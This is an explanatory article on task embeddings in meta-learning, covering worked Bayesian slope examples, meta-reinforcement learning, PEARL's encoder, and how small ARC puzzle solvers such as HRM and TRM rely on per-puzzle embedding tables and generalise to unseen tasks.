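# Task embeddings: inferring which task one faces from past experience, and whether the result generalises to unseen tasks

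## Tasks, hidden variables and what counts as an unseen task

A task embedding is a vector, usually written $z$, that specifies which of many related tasks a neural network is to perform. The network takes $z$ along with the task's ordinary input. Its weights stay the same from task to task and only $z$ changes. The technique belongs to meta-learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Researchers use task embeddings in robot control and visual puzzles, and have found something similar inside language models. The system has to find the right $z$ for each task, and how well it can do so for a task it never trained on is still an open question.

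### A hidden variable and the evidence for it

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) formally defines a task by five components: a loss function, a space of observations, a distribution over starting points, a rule for how one observation leads to the next, and a length. Tasks in the same family normally share the observation space and the length but may differ in the other three components.

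For most purposes, a task is one member of a family of problems whose inputs and outputs have the same form. A hidden variable $w$, such as a rule, a goal or a physical constant, distinguishes it from the others. The system never observes $w$. Instead it gets context, which is experience that bears on $w$, such as worked examples or a record of past actions and their results. It must use the context to compute a task embedding $z$. The conditioned network is the shared network that takes $z$ alongside the input.

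Straight lines through the origin make about the smallest family that has all these parts. To create a task, draw a slope $w$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every example in that task then follows $y = wx + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with variance 1. Suppose the context consists of two examples, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. Taken alone, the first suggests a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 1.5. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior distribution, and the result is again a normal distribution over $w$, with

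$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{1+\sum x_i^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1+\sum x_i^2}.$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from the prior. After the first example, the mean is 2/2 = 1 and the variance is 1/2. After both examples, $\sum x_i y_i$ is 2 + 6 = 8 and $\sum x_i^2$ is 1 + 4 = 5, so the mean is 8/6, or 1.33, and the variance is 1/6. Ordinary least squares, which has no prior, would give 8/5 = 1.6. The estimate with the prior is lower because the prior gives more weight to slopes near zero.

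The natural conditioned network for this family is a single multiplication, $f(x,z)=zx$. With $z = 1.33$ it predicts $y = 4$ at $x = 3$. The posterior depends on the context only through the two sums, 8 and 5, so a vector of two numbers can hold everything the context reveals about the task, however long the context gets. Researchers who use task embeddings hope that a short vector is also enough for families where nobody has a formula.

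### Tasks for agents that act

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the standard description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each action leading from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step, usually with later rewards discounted. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the allotted steps. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that the tasks in a family usually share their states and actions and differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states. In their toy example, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a goal on the circumference, whose position is the hidden variable. The goal stays the same for several episodes, so the agent can search for it in the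 early ones and go straight to it in the later ones.

If the agent knew where the goal was, it would face an ordinary MDP. Because it doesn't, the problem is partially observable. Beck and colleagues define the full state as the task's identity together with the visible state. The agent observes only the visible state, its last action and its last reward. The reward must be included because it may be the only evidence of where the goal is. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) shows that an optimal agent needs only the current state and a posterior $p(w \mid \tau)$, the probability of each task given the experience $\tau$ so far. The agent's uncertainty reduces to this posterior because the task does not change while the agent acts.

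In the slope family, that posterior was the pair 1.33 and 1/6. The second number matters as much as the first for an agent, because an agent that is still unsure of the goal should explore before committing to one. No one can compute the posterior exactly outside the simplest problems, so trained networks either approximate it or map the whole history directly to an action. Beck and colleagues treat the latter approach as a separate class of method.

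### Grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a very different family of tasks. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each input and each output is a two-dimensional grid of integers, drawn as coloured cells. Within one puzzle, a single deterministic rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs and a test input, but is not told the rule. Under the usual scoring, it may make two attempts at the test output, and one of them must be right in every cell. Each puzzle is a task and the demonstration pairs are its context, just as $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ were the context for a slope. In ARC, however, the hidden variable is a rule rather than a number, and no one has a list of the values it can take.

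People can solve these puzzles without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later reached 91.25%. Large general-purpose models also do very well. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on its standard test setup and 100% on one that let the model carry its reasoning from move to move, according to Faisal. The much smaller puzzle models with task embeddings therefore matter for what they reveal about embeddings rather than for their scores.

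### Stored and encoded embeddings

A stored embedding is a free vector that belongs to one training task. With $N$ training tasks there is a table of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and gradient descent adjusts the table and the shared weights $\theta$ together so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_i} \ell\big(f_\theta(x, z_i),\, y\big),$$

where $D_i$ holds the examples of task $i$ and $\ell$ measures the error. No function computes $z_i$ from anything. It ends up wherever gradient descent takes it. In the slope family, with squared error and $f(x,z)=zx$, the entry for the task with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ would settle at 1.6, or at 1.33 if the loss also contained the penalty $z^2$. Task $N+1$ has no entry, and training has produced no rule for making one. Stored embeddings are therefore called transductive: what the system learns concerns the particular tasks in its table.

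An encoded embedding is the output of a trained encoder $g_\phi$, which takes a context $C$ and returns $z = g_\phi(C)$. Training adjusts $\phi$ and $\theta$ to minimise the same sum, with $g_\phi(C_i)$ in place of $z_i$. This approach is inductive because the encoder can be applied to the context of any task in the same format, though its output may not be useful for an unfamiliar task. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) adds the requirement that the order of the examples should not affect the embedding. Averaging a vector computed from each example is a simple way to meet this requirement, and the sums 8 and 5 do not depend on order either.

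The encoder can also save memory and computation. Hu, Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Bayes Transductive Meta-Learning with Synthetic Gradients*, point out that running a separate optimisation for every task takes more of both as the number of tasks grows. They instead train one network to output what those optimisations would have found, an approach known generally as amortised inference.

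A model with a table of stored embeddings can still handle a new task through test-time fitting, which freezes $\theta$ and searches for the $z$ that gives the lowest error on the new task's examples. Deliège and colleagues do this with Vision ARC, a puzzle model that stores a vector of 512 numbers for each training puzzle. This requires a separate optimisation for each new puzzle.

### Other meanings of the same two words

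"Transductive" and "inductive" have at least two more meanings in neighbouring research, and neither of them concerns how a system obtains $z$.

In few-shot learning, a model gets a small set of labelled examples (the support set) and must label some further inputs (the query set). Hu and colleagues call a method inductive if it builds its model of the task from the support set alone, and transductive if it also uses the unlabelled query inputs. They repeat an earlier observation that most existing methods are transductive by accident, because they use batch normalisation, which rescales each input by statistics of the whole batch and so lets the query inputs affect one another. In the slope family, the query inputs would not help, because knowing that the next $x$ is 3 gives no information about $w$. They can help when different tasks have different kinds of inputs.

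ARC researchers use "induction" and "transduction" differently. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues use "induction" for inferring a program that explains the demonstrations, and "transduction" for predicting the test output directly with a neural network. They trained a model of each kind, with the same architecture and training problems, and the two solved different puzzles. The induction model did better at precise computation and at combining several concepts, and the transduction model did better where the concept was perceptual and fuzzy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a recent inductive system that has no task embedding, in which language-model agents write and test transformation programs. It scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

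One model can easily fall on different sides in different senses:

| Model | How it obtains $z$ | Use of unlabelled test inputs | ARC usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encoder computes $z$ from the demonstration pairs and a decoder outputs the grid | inductive | inductive | transductive |
| Vision ARC, with $z$ fitted to the demonstration pairs | transductive | inductive | transductive |
| The few-shot classifier of Hu and colleagues | inductive | transductive | does not apply |

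Deliège and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the fitting of a vector in Vision ARC "rule induction", because the vector is supposed to represent the rule. The words "stored" and "encoded" avoid this confusion.

### Grades of novelty

A claim that a system works on unseen tasks may refer to any of several conditions, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

In the mildest case, the model has already trained on the task and only the input is new. For example, a model trained on the line with slope 1.33 receives $x = 3$ for the first time. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that a classifier's success on new photographs of cats and dogs is no evidence that it could separate cats from horses. This distinction is easy to miss when a model stores an embedding for each task. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch with one learned vector per puzzle,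 and it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC. The training data included those puzzles, with only the test answers hidden, so each puzzle had its own vector from the start and the model was tested on new inputs to trained tasks. The contest format permits this and the result is real, but it is different from solving a puzzle that arrives after training has ended.

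The next kind of unseen task is a held-out task from the training distribution, such as a new slope drawn from the normal distribution that produced the training slopes. Meta-learning methods optimise for this case.

Interpolation means that the new task's parameters lie between those of training tasks. If the training slopes were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a slope of 1.4 would count. When there is one parameter and plenty of training tasks, most held-out tasks are interpolation. Given $n$ training slopes and one new one, all from the same distribution, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the new slope falls outside the training range with probability $2/(n+1)$. That is 20% for nine training tasks and 0.2% for 999. Interpolation becomes less common as the number of parameters grows. If a task had 100 independent parameters, about 18% of new tasks would be out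 of range on at least one of them, even with 999 training tasks.

Recombination is possible only when tasks have separate parts, such as the slope and intercept in $y = ax + b$. Suppose some training tasks have various slopes and $b = 0$, while the others have various intercepts and $a = 0$. The task $y = 2x + 3$ then combines a familiar slope with a familiar intercept, but the two never occurred together in training. Each parameter is within its trained range, so someone who checked each range separately would classify this as interpolation rather than recombination. Deliège and colleagues built a grid version with 121 rules, each of which moves a single cell by up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically. A model might train on "three right" and on "two up" but never on both at once.

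In extrapolation, a parameter or component of the task lies outside anything seen in training, such as a slope of 5 after training on slopes between −2 and 2. The size of the resulting error depends on the prior. For a task with slope 5 and the noiseless examples $(1,5)$ and $(2,10)$, the normal prior gives a posterior mean of 25/6 ≈ 4.17, which rises to 250/51 ≈ 4.90 with ten copies of each example. If the prior is instead uniform between −2 and 2, the estimate can never exceed 2, however much data there is. Beck and colleagues note that generalisation is even harder in this second situation, where the test tasks lie outside the support of the training distribution.

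Sorting a new task into one of these grades requires knowing the parameters, and nobody knows them for ARC. Deliège and colleagues argue that it is usually unclear whether a test puzzle's rule also appeared in the training puzzles, and they found one puzzle in both sets under different identifiers. The number of tasks also depends partly on how they are labelled. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) concerns a small puzzle network that has a separate vector for each altered variant of a puzzle. After training, the vectors for variants of the same puzzle were about as far apart as those for different puzzles.

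### Inference failure and execution failure

In the earlier example, training covered slopes between −2 and 2, and the new task has a slope of 5. If the encoder's output cannot exceed 2 and it returns $z = 2$, the conditioned network, which computes $zx$, outputs 6 at $x = 3$ instead of 15. With $z = 5$, it would have output the correct answer. This is an inference failure, meaning that the method finds the wrong $z$ although some $z$ would make the conditioned network succeed.

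Now suppose the encoder correctly returns 5, but the conditioned network has only received values up to 2 and treats anything larger as 2. The answer at $x = 3$ is again 6. This time no value of $z$ would correct it, so this is an execution failure. Although both systems give the same wrong answer, this one needs a change to the conditioned network rather than the encoder.

The difference shows up when one splits the error. Let $L(z)$ be the conditioned network's expected error on the new task for a given $z$, and let $\hat z$ be the vector that the method inferred. Then

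$$L(\hat z) = \big[L(\hat z) - \min_z L(z)\big] + \min_z L(z).$$

The bracketed term measures the error due to bad inference. The last term is the error that remains with the best possible vector, which includes execution error and any noise that no predictor could remove. One can estimate it by keeping the network fixed and searching for $z$ directly, using as many examples of the new task as are available. If the search finds a vector that works well, the original problem was inference. Otherwise the problem is probably execution, although a search that wasn't thorough may have missed a good vector.

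Deliège and colleagues found a case of the second kind with their grid moves. One network had learned to move a cell one or three places to the right. They used heuristics and constrained optimisation to look for a vector that would combine the two into a move of four places, but found none. They think the failure is in execution, because the network never trained on such sums. The failed search is good evidence that no such vector exists, but not proof, since it might have missed one.

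This distinction has two limits. First, a good method can still infer the wrong $z$. If the true slope behind $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ is 2, the estimate of 1.33 is far off, but no method could do better with that prior and two noisy examples. This counts as an inference failure, but fixing it requires more context rather than a better encoder. Second, the distinction assumes that the conditioned network stays fixed, while many puzzle solvers retrain it on each new task. Deliège and colleagues found that in Vision ARC's original procedure, which adjusts the vector and the network together, the vector often stays close to its random starting value. Freezing it there reduced accuracy only slightly, so a correct answer from that procedure is little evidence that $z$ encodes the rule.

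## One stored vector per task

The simplest way to supply task embeddings is to keep a table with one row for each training task. Every training example comes with an identifier $i$, which is just the number of its task. The identifier selects row $z_i$, the row joins the example's input, and the conditioned network computes an answer from both. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ then changes the row and the shared weights $\theta$ together, to reduce the summed error over all tasks. For a single example from task $i$, one step of gradient descent is

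$$z_i \leftarrow z_i - \eta_z \nabla_{z_i}\ell, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta\, \ell,$$

where $\eta_z$ and $\eta_\theta$ are the learning rates. The other rows stay where they are, because the loss on this example does not depend on them.

Tasks can still affect one another through $\theta$. Suppose the network for the slope family has one shared weight, so that $f_\theta(x,z)=\theta z x$, and training starts from $\theta = 1$, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$. The example $(1,2)$ from task 1 gives a prediction of 1 and a squared error of 1. The gradients for $z_1$ and $\theta$ are both −2, so with learning rates of 0.1 both rise to 1.2, and the prediction improves to 1.44. The prediction for task 2 at $x=1$ also changes, from −1 to −1.2, although row 2 stays the same. A row is meaningful only with the network it was trained with, because doubling every row and halving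 $\theta$ would leave all the predictions unchanged.

A transformer can take the row as extra positions in its input. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this for puzzle solvers. The puzzle's grid is a sequence of positions, each holding a vector of $D$ numbers. A learned lookup turns the puzzle's identifier into a $D \times P$ matrix, which supplies $P$ extra positions. The attention layers can then carry information from these positions to any cell of the grid. The identifiers are arbitrary, so nearby numbers don't indicate similar puzzles.

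### Hidden Parameter MDPs

The idea of giving each task its own latent numbers is older than these puzzle solvers. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, considered tasks that share a goal but differ in their physics, such as swinging bats of different weights and lengths. They assumed that the hidden parameters stay fixed throughout a task and that the agent knows when a new task begins. Leaving out some switches that turn off irrelevant terms, their model predicts how action $a$ changes the $d$-th state variable in task $b$ as

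$$s'_d - s_d \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{bk}\, f_{kad}(s) + \text{noise}.$$

All tasks share the functions $f_{kad}$, but each task $b$ has its own weights $z_{bk}$ ($w_{kb}$ in the paper), which together serve the same purpose as a row in the table. The method learns the functions, the weights and the number of weights $K$ from a batch of earlier tasks.

Unlike a bare table, this model comes with a rule for new tasks. The functions stay fixed, and the new task's weights start from a normal prior centred on the average for earlier tasks. Each observed transition then updates them exactly. The method keeps a precision matrix $P$ (the inverse of the covariance) and a vector $h$, and changes them by

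$$P \leftarrow P + F^\top \Sigma^{-1} F, \qquad h \leftarrow h + F^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta,$$

where $F$ holds the values of the shared functions at the current state, $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance and $\Delta$ is the observed change. The estimate of the weights is $P^{-1}h$. With one function, $f(x) = x$, noise of variance 1 and the earlier prior, this reduces to the slope calculation. The example $(1,2)$ takes $P$ from 1 to 2 and $h$ from 0 to 2, and $(2,3)$ takes them to 6 and 8, which gives 8/6 = 1.33 again.

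Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested the model's predictions on cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They learned the shared functions from seven settings of the pole's mass and length, then gave the model 50 observed transitions from each of 25 settings, all within the same ranges. The model's mean squared error for changes in the pole's angular velocity was $2.5\times10^{-6}$, compared with $1.5\times10^{-5}$ for a single model that pooled the old and new data without distinguishing tasks and $3.7\times10^{-5}$ for one trained only on the 50 new transitions. The latent weights helped considerably here because these changes depend on the pole's mass and length. They made almost no difference to predictions of the pole's angle, since its next value follows from the current angle and velocity regardless of mass and length. They tested prediction and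 not control because the same policy is best for all these poles.

This first model treated uncertainty about the weights as independent of the state, so every training task had to cover the same combinations of states and actions. That is possible with robots, which can be driven through identical positions, but not with patients. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) removed this requirement by feeding the latent weights into a neural network along with the state and action. The network can combine the three in any way that fits the data, and it also estimates its own uncertainty. Later systems use this arrangement, $f_\theta(x,z)$.

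For a new task, their procedure draws latent weights from the prior and runs one exploratory episode. It then fits the latent weights to that episode with the network fixed, and afterwards adjusts the network too. The agent learns its policy mostly from episodes that the resulting model simulates. In a small navigation problem, after one exploratory episode, the agent outperformed four alternatives, including a model trained from scratch and one that ignored differences between tasks. That problem has only two kinds of task, and training had included both, so the agent had to recognise which kind it faced but not handle unfamiliar dynamics.

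Killian and colleagues also found that updating the network too aggressively made it fail to use the latent weights, while updating the latent weights too aggressively made it fail to use the state. Alternating between small updates to each worked best. Vision ARC may have a similar problem, since Deliège and colleagues found that its vector often barely changes when the network is trained at the same time.

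### Puzzles as rows

The best-known recent tables of task vectors belong to two small models that solve ARC puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a 27-million-parameter network in which a fast module and a slow module repeatedly refine an answer. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). With two attempts per test input, HRM scored 40.3% and TRM 44.6% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark.

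Neither model receives a puzzle's demonstration pairs as input when it answers. The pairs become training examples instead. Take a puzzle with three demonstrations and one test input:

1. The pipeline creates about 1,000 variants of the puzzle by rotating, reflecting and recolouring its grids. Each variant gets its own identifier and its own row in the table.
2. Each demonstration in each variant becomes a separate training example, so the puzzle contributes about 3,000 examples, three for each row. The network receives the input grid and the row, and has to produce the output grid.
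3. After training, the network receives the test input in each variant, together with that variant's row. The pipeline undoes the rotation, reflection and recolouring of each answer, and submits the two most common results.

Training includes each puzzle's demonstrations but not its test output. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, describe the puzzle embedding as "the only channel connecting these demonstrations to the held-out test input." The shared weights also learn something from the demonstrations, but they are the same for every puzzle, so only the embedding can indicate which puzzle's rule to apply. HRM and TRM also solve Sudoku, where this problem does not arise because every puzzle has the same rules.

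Jolicoeur-Martineau used a learning rate of 0.01 for the rows and 0.0001 for the rest of the network. One likely reason is that each row is trained on so few examples. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, a full run takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each. Across 1,280 puzzles with 1,000 variants each, that comes to about 450 examples per row, while the shared weights change at every step. Shakhvalieva and colleagues use a separate optimiser for the rows that uses only the sign of each gradient, so a small gradient changes a number as much as a large one.

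Putting the demonstrations in the input would seem more natural and would let the model accept a new puzzle without retraining. HRM's developers told ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC contest, that this design worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that the table did significantly better on ARC itself, which has few puzzles. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

### How much comes from the test puzzles themselves

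ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, examined where HRM's score came from. The original training set held 960 puzzles: 400 from ARC's public training set, 160 from the related benchmark ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation puzzles, represented by their demonstrations. When ARC Prize retrained the model on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, its accuracy with two attempts fell from 41% to 31%, about three quarters of the original score.

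ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns each evaluation puzzle from that puzzle's own demonstrations, and that other puzzles help only to a limited extent. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the 400 puzzles in the reduced run still shared one network and each could benefit from the other 399. ARC Prize acknowledged this and guessed that training on one puzzle at a time would give about 21%, the score of an earlier system that works that way. If so, about half of the original 41% would depend on other puzzles. By contrast, *Test-time Adaptation* reports informally that training on puzzles singly or together seems able to reach similar accuracy, though joint training needs less computation. How much the puzzles help one another is therefore unsettled.

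The network's design seems to matter less than this training procedure. When ARC Prize replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline, including the repeated refinement of answers, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM.

ARC Prize also ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles that its developers had never seen, and it scored 32%. ARC Prize considered the drop from 41% on the public puzzles to be on the high side of normal variation, since nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty. It noted that a model overfitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less. The result is good evidence that the whole procedure, including training, works on new puzzles. It does not show that an already trained HRM can solve them, because HRM works only with identifiers it has trained on. The hidden puzzles' demonstrations had to be included in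 training before the model could attempt their test inputs, so the run combined training and testing and took more than nine hours.

### Removing the identifier

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (December 2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues tested how much TRM relies on its table. They ran a trained copy of the model, released by ARC Prize, on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. They changed only the identifiers and kept the network, the grids and the vote over 1,000 variants the same. Accuracy here is how often the answer with the most votes was right.

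| Identifier given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The puzzle's own | 40% |
| One fixed "blank" identifier for every puzzle | 0% |
| A random identifier belonging to something else | 0% |

By comparison, dropping the vote and using a single unaltered input reduced accuracy only to 29.25%. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest the table may work like a "neural hash map", in which each identifier retrieves a stored program and the shared network runs it. They present this as a hypothesis because they measured only the model's answers, not its internal workings.

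Their paper also states that "evaluation IDs do not overlap with training IDs", which appears to contradict the procedure described above. But according to the documentation that ARC Prize published with this copy of TRM, the command that built its training data included the training, evaluation and ConceptARC puzzles, with the evaluation set specified as the test set. Wang and colleagues describe the same arrangement for HRM, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe it for recursive models in general. So the evaluation puzzles' identifiers were trained, through those puzzles' demonstrations.

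The ablation leads to the same conclusion. The network receives one input grid and one row. If an evaluation puzzle's row had never been trained, nothing in the input would indicate the puzzle's rule, and a score of 40% would be practically impossible. The statement is true only in the narrower sense that the evaluation puzzles have different identifiers from the puzzles in ARC's official training set. Roye-Azar and colleagues use it to argue that the model had not memorised the test answers. They are right, but the reason is that training withheld the test outputs. The rows for those puzzles had been trained on everything else.

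The zeros show that this copy of TRM depends on having the right key, but not that the shared network is only a lookup device. A network that computes $zx$ perfectly for any slope would also fail at $x = 3$ if it received another task's $z$. Even a person who saw only a test grid, with no demonstrations, could not work out the intended rule. Given a random identifier, TRM may well have applied another puzzle's rule correctly to the grid, which would still count as a wrong answer. Comparing its outputs with the answers that rule should give would help distinguish a general interpreter of rules from a collection of memorised responses, but Roye-Azar and colleagues reported only accuracy.

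### The size of the table

TRM's reputation as a tiny model rests on a count that leaves out the table. *Test-time Adaptation* gives the arithmetic for 1,000 puzzles with 1,000 variants each and 512 numbers per row:

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 512 = 512 \text{ million}.$$

That is about 73 times the 7 million parameters of the shared network. Jolicoeur-Martineau describes TRM as having less than 0.01% of the parameters of most large language models it beat. DeepSeek R1, one of those models, has 671 billion parameters, and TRM would still have only about 0.08% as many with the table included. Each answer also uses only one row of the table, so running the model takes little compute. But most of the parameters that training adjusts are specific to one variant of one puzzle.

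The table could probably be much smaller. ARC Prize found that HRM did almost as well with 300 variants per puzzle, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result. With 30 variants, the table for 1,000 puzzles would hold about 15 million numbers. *Test-time Adaptation* used one vector for each puzzle and a separate code for the rotation, reflection and recolouring. This reduced the puzzle vectors to 512,000 numbers, but the model performed worse. The cause is unclear. Separate rows might act as a kind of regularisation, although one would then expect the rows of related variants to grow more alike than they do.

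Each row trains on only two or three pairs, so its 512 numbers have room to store details of those grids as well as the rule. The augmentations do not obviously prevent this, because every variant has its own row.

### What carries over to new puzzles

Testing what the shared network has learned requires puzzles that were absent from its original training. A new puzzle has no row, so TRM's code creates one for each variant and sets it to the average of the trained rows. In the slope family, this would mean starting from the average slope. Random starting values worked less well, according to *Test-time Adaptation*. The new rows must then be trained on the new puzzle's demonstrations.

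*Test-time Adaptation* trained TRM on public puzzles, then continued training both the network and the rows on the demonstrations of hidden puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. After 12,500 further steps, it scored 6.67%. The original training had taken more than 700,000 steps to reach 10% on the public evaluation puzzles, and its score was still close to zero at 10,000 to 20,000 steps. The head start must have come mainly from the shared network, because the rows for the new puzzles began without any information about them. This is direct evidence against the view that the network learns nothing of general use. However, the scores are noisy, with slightly different submissions based on the same trained model ranging from 3.33% to 6.67%.

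The paper suggests that much of this shared knowledge may concern basics such as grid sizes and colours rather than the transformations that make up the rules. Training only the new rows, with the network frozen, gave a score near zero, so the head start helped only when the network was trained too.

Rows are also hard to replace once a network has trained with them. In one run, the record of which row belonged to which variant was lost, so further training on the same puzzles had to start with fresh rows. After 72,000 more steps, the model scored 3.33% on the hidden puzzles instead of 6.67%. The difference could be noise, but *Test-time Adaptation* suggests that the new rows may have learned details of the grids instead of general transformations. Later checkpoints avoid this problem. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* includes the complete dataset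 used to build its table, so anyone who continues the training can match each variant to its existing row.

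## Encoders that read episodes

A table of stored embeddings needs further training before it can serve a new task. An encoder computes $z$ from experience, so an agent can start adapting after its first few actions without changing its weights. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced PEARL, which uses such an encoder, in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. Later work often modifies PEARL or uses it as a baseline.

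### From the first episode to adapted behaviour

PEARL trains three networks. The encoder turns experience into a distribution over $z$. The actor, or policy, chooses an action based on the current state and a value of $z$. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and it is used only during training.

One of the test problems is a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, that must run at a target speed it is never told. Training covers 100 target speeds and testing uses 30 others. An episode lasts 200 steps. On a new speed, the agent proceeds as follows:

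1. The context is empty, so the agent draws $z$ from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. It keeps this $z$ for the whole episode, and so runs in whatever way the actor has learned to associate with it.
2. Every step adds one transition to the context, consisting of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The encoder turns each transition into its own Gaussian distribution over $z$ and multiplies these Gaussians together.
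3. The agent draws a new $z$ from the product, acts on it for the next episode, and adds the new transitions to the context. It then repeats this step.

The product narrows as evidence accumulates, so successive draws of $z$ become more alike and the agent behaves more consistently. Rakelly and colleagues measured final performance after two episodes of evidence.

For a context of $N$ transitions $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the encoder's output is

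$$q_\phi(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2\big),$$

where a neural network computes $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n^2$ from $c_n$ alone. A product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian once it is rescaled to integrate to 1. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the factors' precisions, and its mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision:

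$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Suppose $z$ is one-dimensional and two transitions give $\mathcal{N}(1, 1)$ and $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.5)$, where the second number is the variance. The precisions are 1 and 2, which sum to 3, so the variance of the product is 1/3. The mean is $(1\times 1 + 2\times 2)/3 = 5/3$, which is closer to 2 because the second transition was more informative.

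The exact calculation for the slope family also has this form. With noise of variance 1, an example $(x,y)$ contributes the factor $\mathcal{N}(y/x,\, 1/x^2)$, so $(1,2)$ gives $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ and $(2,3)$ gives $\mathcal{N}(1.5, 0.25)$. Multiplying both by the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ yields a mean of 8/6 and a variance of 1/6, as before. When there is some context, PEARL's formula has no separate factor for the prior. Without that factor, the same two examples would give a mean of 1.6, the least-squares answer. PEARL instead uses the prior during training, through a penalty on distributions that are far from it.

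### What the product ignores

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so PEARL's encoder ignores the order of the transitions. Rakelly and colleagues chose this deliberately. If the state contains everything that affects what happens next, and the task stays the same, each transition is separate evidence about the task and its position in the sequence adds nothing. They also tried a recurrent network, which processes transitions in order and carries a memory from one to the next. On the half-cheetah speed problem, it performed about as well as the order-independent encoder but took longer to train.

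The argument fails when the state omits relevant information. For example, suppose a machine has three buttons, A, B and C, and no display. In one task, C gives a reward only if the previous press was A. In another, it gives a reward only if the previous press was B. The agent presses A, C, B, C. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 in the first task and 0, 0, 0, 1 in the second. Both contexts contain the same four transitions: A without a reward, B without a reward, C with a reward and C without one. Any encoder that ignores order must return the same $z$ for both tasks, even though the order of events identifies the task. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) criticises PEARL on these grounds, as unsuited to partially observable environments and to tasks with long-range temporal dependencies.

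The product's variance can also be too small, even when order is irrelevant. Each factor depends on one transition alone, so the encoder can't recognise a repeat. If an agent stands in an empty spot for ten steps in a deterministic world, it learns nothing after the first step, but the ten identical factors reduce the variance to a tenth of what one would give. Disagreement between factors doesn't increase the uncertainty either. Replacing $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.5)$ in the earlier example with $\mathcal{N}(20, 0.5)$ moves the mean to 13.7 but leaves the variance at 1/3.

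### Acting on one guess or on the whole belief

PEARL's actor receives one draw from the distribution over $z$ and acts for a whole episode as if that draw were correct. This is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in simpler problems. The alternative is to give the policy the distribution itself, so that its actions can depend on how uncertain the agent is.

This can matter a lot when an agent has to search for a goal. Suppose a corridor has four cells, and the goal is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts just outside the first cell and has four steps. Each step moves it one cell or keeps it in place, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the goal cell.

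An agent that samples a guess walks to the guessed cell and stays there. If the goal is further on, it earns nothing. If the goal is nearer, the agent passes through it, collects a single reward and keeps walking, because $z$ does not change until the episode ends. In the first episode, it earns 1 on average over all goals and guesses, and finds the goal with probability 10/16. An agent that acts on the whole belief walks forward until a reward appears and then stops. It always finds the goal and earns 2.5 on average, as much as an agent that knows the goal from the start. Searching the corridor loses no reward because every cell lies on the way to the next. In most environments, even the best search loses some.

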